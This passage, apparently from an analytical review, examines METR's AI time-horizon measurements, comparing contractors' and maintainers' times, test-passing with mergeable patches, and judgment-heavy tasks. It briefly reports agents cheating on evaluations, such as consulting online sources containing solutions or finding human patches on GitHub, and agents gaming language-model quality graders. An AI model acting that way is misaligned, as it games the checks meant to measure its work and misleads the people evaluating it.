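| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min (1) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Change how a statistical method weights runs | 20 min | 113 min (0.25) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
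| Split issue, long part | 235 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split issue, short part | 5 min | 69 min (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Another 20-minute issue | 20 min | not timed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min (0.75) | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The finding that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers comes from these times. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the maintainers could not yet accept that contractor's solution. The contractor on the short part of the split issue also worked on a slightly different version.

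On average, the agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers', but this does not hold issue by issue. For the four issues with both times, a curve with β = 1 and o1's horizon of 39 minutes predicts a mean success rate of 31% from the contractors' times and 83% from the maintainers'. The model's mean score was 43%, closer to the prediction from the contractors' times. But o1 scored 0.85 or more on two of the issues and 0 on the other two, and neither set of times explains that split.

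The contractors were often slow because they didn't know the tools and had to look up what a program or a statistical technique was. The agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase around the task. Because these difficulties were different, it is partly a coincidence that the contractors' times matched agents' success better, and the match may not hold for newer models or other codebases.

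METR's horizons count newcomers' hours, so an employer would have to convert those hours to work out which of an experienced employee's tasks an agent could take over. In *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks*, tuesdaybornwhale objects that METR's method deprives people of context, an advantage they probably rely on in their real jobs.

But the conversion factor may be smaller for longer tasks. If an outsider needs an hour to learn their way around the code, a five-minute job takes them 65 minutes, or 13 times as long, while an eight-hour job takes nine hours. Similarly, recordings show that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

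Kwa and colleagues also timed contractors on six issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in public code. The benchmark's annotators had estimated how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. The four issues they estimated at under 15 minutes took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two they estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, within the estimated range. Six issues are too few to establish a rule, but these times are consistent with contractors needing a fixed amount of time to get started on each issue.

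Horizons may start lower and grow faster when task length is measured by insiders' time. On SWE-bench Verified, with the annotators' estimates as task lengths, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds, about an eighth of its horizon on METR's tasks. o1 had a horizon of 51 minutes, longer than its 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days, half as long as on METR's tasks for models from 2024. A lack of context can therefore make agents look much worse on short jobs without slowing the growth of their horizons.

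This argument covers only context that an agent can pick up by reading code. New employees take weeks or months to learn how an organisation works, and much of what they learn isn't written down. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as a milestone partly because new employees start to be useful around then, and an agent with a one-month horizon might be able to acquire context as they do. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't test this ability.

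### Computer use, driving and freelance jobs

The messiness ratings compare tasks within software and research. METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, examined whether horizons grow at similar rates elsewhere, using published results from nine other benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving system. Many benchmarks have only one published overall score per model. For these, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own suite and estimated the horizon that would produce the published score. The task lengths were often estimates too.

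Horizons in competition maths, science questions and competitive programming were 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of this range. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a computer or a website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter and about two years behind, but grew at similar rates. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

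The computer-use result shows that horizons can be very far apart and still grow at similar rates, as the fixed-delay model predicts. But it is weak evidence about messiness, because the tasks in both benchmarks have checkable results and the agents may have struggled mainly with seeing and clicking. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, although METR doubted that poor clicking could explain the results on WebArena. METR considered the OSWorld horizons highly uncertain because the benchmark had only overall scores and was the only one of its kind. METR also had too few domains with short horizons to tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

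Driving improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It is the only domain in the study with data from real use, and it has many of the features on the messiness list, such as changing surroundings, other people and irreversible mistakes. The slow growth fits the view that progress is slower outside benchmarks, but it may have little to do with messiness, because a car's driving system is a different technology from a language-model agent and METR measured its reliability with a different method.

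A reader commenting on Transformer, which published Witkin's article, cited the comparison across domains as evidence that the trend isn't specific to software engineering, and asked critics to write down exactly where they expected the trend to fail. Witkin replied that the other benchmarks share METR's problems. He said that annotators guess many of the task times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and AI companies train their models hard for all of them. He thought METR's graph should change the opinion only of someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all.

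His point about training is the most serious. Errors in task times would produce similar doubling times in several fields only if they followed a particular pattern, but companies that train for every popular benchmark could raise scores on all of them at once. METR had listed a similar caveat and concluded that nobody knew how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The agreement between benchmarks therefore supports the trend in many fields for tasks that a program can check, but it is little evidence about other work.

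SWE-Lancer, a benchmark from OpenAI, contains about 1,400 programming jobs from the freelance site Upwork, with total pay of more than a million dollars. o1's success rate had no significant correlation with the price of a job, although agents should succeed less often at better-paid jobs if those jobs take longer. METR found this surprising because the jobs require skills very similar to those its own suite tests, and it advised against calculating a horizon in dollars. Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that he still didn't know the reason.

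Price may be a poor measure of working time, because it can also depend on urgency or the client's budget. If it is a good measure, something other than length determines whether agents succeed at these jobs, and a time horizon would mean little for them. The pattern would resemble one in which some tasks are impossible for an agent, whatever their length. Timing programmers on a sample of the jobs could show which explanation is right.

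Computer-use benchmarks have since moved to longer tasks. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June 2026, agents now fail mainly because they lose track of information, act too late, misunderstand the subject, don't check their work properly or drift from the original goal, rather than because they can't operate the screen or write code. In one failure, the agent correctly decided from a screenshot to close a pop-up window, but the pop-up had moved by the time it clicked. Agents also ignored incoming messages that should have changed what they were doing, and left information they had gathered early out of the finished product hundreds of steps later.

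These failures involve several features from METR's list, including changing surroundings and the lack of a ready-made check. The weakness that probably shortened computer-use horizons in 2025 now matters less, and messiness accounts for more of the failures. But a list of failures can't be converted into a horizon, so it doesn't show how much of the 40- to 100-fold gap remains.

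## Code that passes tests and code that maintainers would accept

When horizons differ between two benchmarks, the cause may be the tasks, the tools or the scoring. METR has twice kept the tasks the same and changed only the scoring, each time first running automated tests on the agents' code and then having people decide whether it was good enough to use. In open-source software, a project's maintainers make that decision when they merge a proposed change or send it back.

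### Eighteen issues scored twice

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 issues from two large open-source projects: 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. Each issue had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the tests the human author had written for the same change. METR's staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues and judged whether it could go into the project without substantial extra work.

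The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). Its benchmark horizon was about an hour. With β = 1, that predicts 43% success on tasks that take 1.3 hours. So by the usual test-based scoring, these real issues were about as hard as METR's own tasks. But METR read 15 of the attempts and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
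|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every attempt had at least three of the five defects. One task was to write a function that cuts up a string by visible characters, so that an emoji built from several codes counts as one. The agent's version passed the human author's 26 test cases, but it did not use an existing library function that counts such characters, included needless input checks, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

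Repairing an attempt would have taken 42 minutes on average, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The second figure is about a third of the time a maintainer needed to write an average change from scratch. METR calls these estimates very rough, but they suggest that an attempt can save work even if nobody could merge it as it stands.

Requiring code to meet more standards can lower an agent's chance of success, just as adding steps to a task can. If an agent meets each of five independent standards 80% of the time, it meets all five only 33% of the time. If it meets each one 95% of the time, it meets all five 77% of the time. A very low acceptance rate can therefore rise quickly if agents improve moderately on every standard.

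The sample is too small to show that the acceptance rate is zero. If 18% of such attempts were ready to merge, a sample of 15 would still contain none about 5% of the time. METR's staff also weren't maintainers of these projects, and many other codebases have less strict standards.

### Maintainers review the patches

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) fixed some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for issues in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them. The other 31 were included to check whether the tests reject good code, which happened on one issue out of 27. The agents used five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

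METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch. It asked them to review as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. The maintainers didn't have the automatic checks that usually run on a new patch, so METR told them the patches had passed tests.

Maintainers don't always agree on what is good enough. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to a mergeable patch. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose acceptance rate is 34% gets a score of 50%.

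After correcting for the maintainers' strictness with human patches, their acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. This means they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the correction, the difference was 35 points.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Earlier audits looked mainly for incorrect behaviour. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one that found 7.8% of passing patches from three systems to be incorrect. Maintainers expect more than correct behaviour, and *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) points out that a patch that does what the issue asks can still contain duplicated logic, fragile assumptions or poor error handling.

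The type of failure also changed between models. Claude Opus 4 had hardly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches now failed only because of poor code quality, not because they failed the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Anthropic's models, but its code quality was much worse.

### From usable patches to a usable horizon

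A lower success rate also means a shorter horizon. Suppose an agent attempts tasks that take a person an hour, 60% of its patches pass the tests, and maintainers accept half of those. Its usable success rate is

0.6 × 0.5 = 30%

With β = 1, the agent's 50% horizon by tests is 60 × 0.6/0.4 = 90 minutes. Its horizon for usable work must be shorter than an hour, because usable success at one hour is only 30%. If usable success follows a curve with the same slope, it reaches 50% at 60 × 0.3/0.7 = 26 minutes, and the gap factor is 3.5.

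This calculation assumes that maintainers accept a larger share of passing patches on shorter tasks. At 26 minutes, 78% of patches would pass the tests, and maintainers would have to accept 64% of those for half of all patches to be usable. If they accepted half at every length, the agent would have no 50% horizon for usable work, because fewer than half of its patches would be usable unless every patch passed. With a shallower slope (β = 0.6 instead of 1), the same fall from 60% to 30% gives a larger gap factor of 8.

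METR made the conversion for its five models, using the benchmark's estimates of how long each issue takes a person.

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers | Gap factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min | 6–7 |

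If time horizons double every 131 days, a gap factor of 7 is a delay of about a year. But the issues cover a narrow range of lengths, and those lengths are estimated in broad bands such as 15 minutes to an hour, so METR had to extrapolate to get some of these horizons. The fits also seem to use the maintainers' uncorrected decisions. If so, part of each factor comes from strictness that human contributors also face. METR considers a large gap well established, but not its exact size.

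### Whether acceptance kept pace

The corrected acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are included. Acceptance also rose more slowly than the test scores on Sphinx and pytest, but it seems to have risen faster on scikit-learn.

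Even a reliable difference in percentage points wouldn't mean that maintainers were accepting a shrinking share of passing patches. Test scores rose by 28 points a year, according to a rough fit to METR's counts. If maintainers had accepted a constant 55% of passing patches after the correction, acceptance would have risen by about 15 points a year, which is 13 points less. The measured difference is smaller than 13 points, so the share they accepted probably didn't fall and may have risen a little.

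The horizon estimates are too uncertain to show whether the gap is a fixed delay or is growing. METR's interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months in one direction to two months in the other. The factor rises from 2 for the oldest model to 6 or 7 for the newest, which suggests a growing gap, but nearly all of that rise comes from the oldest model. The factor barely changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Sonnet 4.5.

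Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models hadn't become better at programming for over a year. It tests three trend lines by predicting each model's acceptance rate from those of the other models. A flat line had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with one step at the end of 2024 and 0.0129 for METR's gentle upward slope.

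Those errors correspond to typical misses of 10 and 11 percentage points, which are nearly the same. Each acceptance rate comes from fewer than a hundred issues, so chance makes it uncertain by several points. The flat stretch also covers only the seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5's poor code quality lowers acceptance in its later half. Five models are too few to establish that acceptance was flat, though the data don't show a clear rise during 2025 either. As the post notes, nobody had measured newer models as carefully.

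### Instructions and a second attempt

In both studies, an agent had one attempt and no reviewer's comments to work from. Human contributors usually revise their patches after review, and the human patches in the control had already been through that process, so the comparison favours people. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Letting the agent revise its patches after review could make a large difference. In the one-hour example, 30% of all patches pass the tests but fail the review. If the agent could repair half of those after reading the comments, its usable success would rise from 30% to 45%, and its horizon from 26 to 49 minutes. But each round of comments takes a maintainer's time, and trials with experienced developers have measured how much time people lose checking AI output.

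The agents also had little information about each project's standards. In the 2025 study, METR used a simple agent without special tools and told it to test the solution, run any formatting checks and explain how to verify the result. Most attempts still had formatting errors and too few tests. METR thought that project-specific instructions with good examples might close part of the gap. Better instructions would help more with conventions that can be written down than with design judgements that maintainers make only when they see the code.

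### Benchmarks that score code quality

In June 2026, Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark that gives agents some of this information. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Each task comes with a short request and the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch.

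A patch with any such fault scores zero. Other patches get a score for how many further criteria they meet, weighted by importance. Programs test the behaviour and check that the patch changes only what it needs to, while a language model judges qualities such as readability. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code. If the tests pass there, they don't detect the problem the patch is meant to fix.

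Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. In one task, it had to replace every warning in a C++ program with a call to a new function. For warnings of several lines, it used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its output, the first line will go to the new place and the rest won't. The maintainer treated this as a reason not to merge the code.

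These scores show that written guidelines don't remove the problem. How much the guidelines help is unclear, because Lu and colleagues don't compare the same agents with and without them. The agents again had no chance to revise their work after review. The scores are also a poor estimate of how often maintainers would accept agents' work on ordinary issues, because the designers wanted difficult tasks.

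By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% and GPT-6 Astra 53.3% on version 1.1 of FrontierCode. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, this version gives zero to runs in which the agent used the internet unfairly, for example by consulting a source that contains the solution. METR excluded runs for the same reason in 2025, after its agent found some of the human patches on GitHub.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) then set stricter standards for correctness and design. The same two models dropped to 45.5% and 42.8%, and others dropped further, such as Gemini 4 Argon, which went from 47.5% to 26.3%. Models that had been within eight points on version 1.1 were now up to 22 points apart. The reference solutions also changed 89% more lines on average, so the stricter standards account for only part of the drop. A patch can't score above 100%, so the share of patches without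 a blocking fault is at least as high as the score. Opus 5.5 therefore met the maintainers' hard requirements in at least 45% of its attempts.

FrontierCode doesn't publish separate horizons for passing tests and for mergeability. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) matches METR's design more closely, scoring 2026 agents on the same coding tasks for function and for security. Compagna's employer, Endor Labs, sells security software. Security is only one of a maintainer's concerns, but tests of function often miss it. The last column of the table converts the two success rates into a gap factor, assuming β = 1 for both.

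| Agent and model | Working code | Secure code | Implied gap factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 8 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 9 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 6 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 12 |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the odds of success slightly more than doubled on both measures, which is consistent with a fixed delay. Fable 5.1 beats Opus 5 by much more on function than on security, which suggests a growing gap. Two pairs of models are too few to tell which pattern holds, but their results show that large differences between working and acceptable code persisted into September 2026.

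Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined merged changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster. Only 18 of 30 delivered the improvement on their main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made performance worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Acceptance can therefore overstate success when the benefit is hard to see by reading the code.

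Automatic quality scores could help close the gap, because laboratories could train agents on them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) already uses a language model to grade patches for clarity, design and fit with the project, and reserves the lowest grade for faults that should block a merge. METR argued in 2025 that if such judges provide useful training signals, the difference between the two kinds of scoring is less likely to be a lasting barrier. But agents could also learn to earn high grades without writing code that maintainers want, so new measurements would still need maintainers to review some patches.

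## Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

Most of the patches that maintainers reviewed for METR would have taken a person a few hours at most, and all came with automated tests. Many jobs take much longer, and many have no tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results on work that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America, which summarised MIT Technology Review's article on the update, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite. It also added more open-ended ones, including judgment tasks, whose results only an expert can assess.

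### A working week on clean tasks

The trend on clean tasks continued. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

These two figures are roughly consistent if "working week" means a 50% horizon of 40 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Going from one hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at 3.6 months per doubling. Astra came out about 18 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At the same pace, agents would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) about seven months after Astra.

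A doubling time of 3.6 months is 110 days, almost the same as METR's first estimate of 109 days for models released from 2024 on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 89 days. The longer tasks therefore show no sign of a plateau or a further speed-up. The estimates may cover different periods, so small differences between them mean little.

METR needed longer tasks because strong models were solving nearly all the short ones. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*. *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that short tasks can't make up for a lack of long ones because they add little information about a strong model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes. On a logistic curve, the information from one attempt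 is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at p = 50% and 0.02 at p = 98%, so the 82 short tasks help locate the horizon about as much as six tasks near the 50% point.

The post asks why METR hadn't added more long tasks. Cost is probably part of the reason. Another LessWrong post, *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. METR uses only successful attempts to set a task's length, so it might need far more hours. In its older data, people succeeded on little more than a fifth of 12-hour tasks. At a success rate of one in five, METR would need ten attempts per task to get two successes, or up to 16,000 hours for the 50 tasks, although people who give up early would reduce the total.

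METR therefore often has to estimate how long a task takes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that 29% of the 228 task lengths in the January 2026 suite came from an expert's estimate because METR had no valid timings. Newsroom America also describes the lengths of the newly added tasks as estimates.

### How errors in human times affect the trend

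METR thinks 80% of its researchers' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. If the errors on 30 long tasks were independent, they would largely cancel, and the average would be off by a factor of less than 1.3 in 80% of cases. But if a few people guess all the lengths and share a bias, adding tasks won't reduce that bias. A shared error of a factor of four would turn a horizon of 40 hours into one of 10 or 160.

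How the bias affects the doubling time depends on whether it changes with task length. The table applies several possible errors to a time horizon that rises from one hour to 40 hours in 19 months, as it would if it doubled every 3.6 months.

| Error in the human times | Corrected horizon of the best agents | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 hours | 3.6 months |
| Every length four times too long | 10 hours | 3.6 months |
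| Correct at one hour, twice too long at 40 hours | 20 hours | 4.4 months |
| Correct at one hour, four times too long at 40 hours | 10 hours | 5.8 months |
| Twice too long at one hour, correct at 40 hours | 40 hours | 3.0 months |

The last row could occur if outsiders need a fixed amount of time to get started, which lengthens short tasks the most.

Thomas Kwa replied to METR's critics that errors correlated with task length would barely change the long-run trend, and a simple calculation supports him. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13.3 doublings. A bias that grows to a factor of four over this range removes two doublings, which lengthens the doubling time by 18%. If the bias grows by the same factor between one hour and 40 hours, it lengthens the doubling time by 60%. The six-year exponential trend therefore holds even with quite large errors in the human times,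 but the exact pace since early 2025 and the claim that agents' time horizons have reached a full working week are more sensitive to such errors.

### Why a tenfold longer task may not be much harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks and 26 models, the last of them Claude Mythos Preview. They replaced METR's formula with

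log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log2 t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α is the model's ability and β is a slope that all models share. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR's method makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let f be any smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer, and estimated one curve for all the models together.

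Their fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty, which can lie above or below the curve, and allows for similarities within the 79 families of related tasks. The idea comes from item-response theory, which psychologists use to estimate both pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers.

The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For an AI, a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical two-minute one. So a model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both horizons grow tenfold.

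To check that the flexible curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the models' results on them. Both flexible versions scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The new horizons for some of these models lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the correction barely changes current horizons.

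Nguyen and Fithian suggest that in a flat stretch, difficulty may be hard to predict, or human time may be the wrong predictor. One possible reason is that METR's testers spent some of their time on short tasks just reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Agents have little trouble with either, so this time makes a task longer without making it harder for them.

Nguyen and Fithian's re-analysis doesn't overturn the exponential growth. When they rescale the estimated abilities (α) and plot them directly, they get almost exactly METR's chart (R² = 0.996). So models did improve steadily, but the difference between a 4-minute and a 15-minute horizon exaggerates how much they improved at that stage.

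Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks may not follow the straight line either. If difficulty rose only half as fast with each doubling of task length beyond 16 hours, and models kept improving at the same pace, their horizons would double every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6. If difficulty rose twice as fast, horizons would double every 7.2 months. A bend in METR's trend at these lengths could therefore come from the new tasks rather than the new models. The analysis covers only the January suite, so it can't show whether difficulty rises at a different rate for the tasks METR added in November.

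The time a task takes humans may also be a poor predictor of AI success in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, who found only a weak relationship between the two across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR had the same problem with video-understanding tasks. Even for mathematical programming puzzles, whose answers a program can check, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) concludes that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the mix of problems. METR's logistic curve and an exponential decay like Ord's ranked the models in much the same way in that dataset, so the form of the curve seems to matter less than the baseline and the problems chosen.

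### Designing evaluations and assessing arguments

METR chose judgment tasks relevant to automating AI research. Two weeks earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had examined such automation at one laboratory. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and foresee how a model could get a high score without having that ability. No program can check these choices, and a flaw may not show until someone builds and runs the evaluation. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared their performance with people's.

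The press reports don't fully agree about the AI-designed evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also says that Claude Opus 5.5 and other newer models reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on work that needs judgment.

The two findings in Newsroom America's report could both be true if the bar is lower than what METR's staff would find useful. Suppose the quality of a model's designs varies around an average exactly at the bar, and only designs at least two standard deviations above it are useful. Half the designs would clear the bar, but only about 2% would be useful, and a set of 20 would have a 63% chance of containing no useful design. Faisal's statement is harder to reconcile with METR's own label, though he may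 simply be counting "borderline" as a failure. Either way, models improved a lot in a year but still hadn't given METR an evaluation that its staff wanted.

The length of the task, rather than a lack of judgment, could explain the low quality of the designs, since designing a good evaluation takes a long time. If it takes a person 80 hours, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and β = 1 would succeed only a third of the time on a clean task of that length. METR would need both the human time and the agents' success rate to separate the effect of judgment from that of length.

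The philosophical arguments are more informative here. A person can presumably read and score an argument within an hour, and the same agent should succeed on about 98% of clean one-hour tasks. If models still do worse than people, length can't be the reason. Failure on short tasks would be consistent with some tasks being impossible for an agent at any length, but it could also mean that judgment makes every task harder.

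Newsroom America also reports that models fell short of people here, but this doesn't imply a permanent limit. In evaluation design, models rose from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it in a year, which is evidence against a ceiling just below the bar. Horizons on clean tasks would have grown tenfold over the same year if they doubled every 3.6 months. Nobody can say whether judgment improved more slowly, because the two grades can't be converted into hours.

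Slower progress on tasks that need judgment would be unsurprising, because it is hard to use automatic checks to train models on something like choosing a research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and maths, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models had no access to external tools. Recent training hasn't focused on that setup, but Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

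### Why nobody has a trend for judgment tasks

Suppose METR had 20 judgment tasks and a model succeeded at half of them. The standard error of its success rate would be 11 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two such models would be 16 points. A real improvement from 40% to 60% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 80 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be eight points, but if an expert took two hours to score each result, METR would need 160 hours of scoring for every model.

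Running each task several times helps only to a limited extent, because further attempts mostly repeat the first result. When a model attempts the same task in METR's suite repeatedly, it succeeds every time or fails every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen in about 60% of cases if the attempts were independent. Estimating the trend well therefore requires more tasks, each with its own expert assessment.

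Experts also disagree with each other. In METR's small experiment on scoring code by hand, the contractors' scores correlated at 50–60%. If two experts' scores of philosophical arguments correlate at 0.55, even a model whose scores always matched the true quality would reach a correlation of only √0.55 = 0.74 with one of them. Comparing it with the average of four experts would raise this to 0.91 but take four times as much work. This limit makes differences between models harder to see, but it doesn't explain why models did worse than the people they were compared with, because it applies to those people too.

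METR can't easily hire more graders either, because contractors would first have to learn what its own researchers already know about which evaluations would be useful to it. The graders' standards may also change over the years, for example because a design that was original in 2025 is familiar by 2026. To prevent this, METR could mix old and new designs and have its staff score them without knowing which model produced them, but each new comparison would then take more staff time.

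Automatic scoring greatly reduces the work people have to do but doesn't eliminate it. METR runs each clean task six times, and the roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software breaks down and people have to check runs where the agent may have cheated. On judgment tasks, people have to assess every result, including failures where the agent didn't cheat.

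METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check, according to Newsroom America. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticized claims of rapid AI progress, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Models also seem to fall short on real delegated work, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates below 50% on research tasks of only two to eight hours.

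METR has also compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person produce equal improvements; beyond it, the person is cheaper. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers have cut the time to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of speed-up, but called this figure very uncertain. Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, compared with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the whole project. Training time is easy to measure, so a lack of feedback can't explain why the agents stopped improving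 so early. Finding good ideas may have been the harder part. Contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the maintainer thought many of the agents' ideas were unoriginal. METR didn't test Opus 5 or other newer models, which might do better.

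## Trials of AI tools with experienced developers

In the comparisons so far, agents worked alone and people judged the results. But many developers work with AI, and METR has run two trials to measure their uplift, the change in a person's speed or output when they work with AI. In the 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, even though the models did well on coding benchmarks. In the repeat, which began in August 2025, developers were probably faster with AI, but the comparison was unreliable because many of them no longer wanted to work without it.

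### A coin flip for each task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits (recorded changes to the code). The projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code on average.

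Each developer listed tasks that they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. One task was to fix a function that split text into sentences but treated every exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI or 45 minutes with it. The task was assigned to be done without AI, and it took 24 minutes.

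Earlier field studies counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise these counts without making anyone more productive, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks in advance and measuring how long each took.

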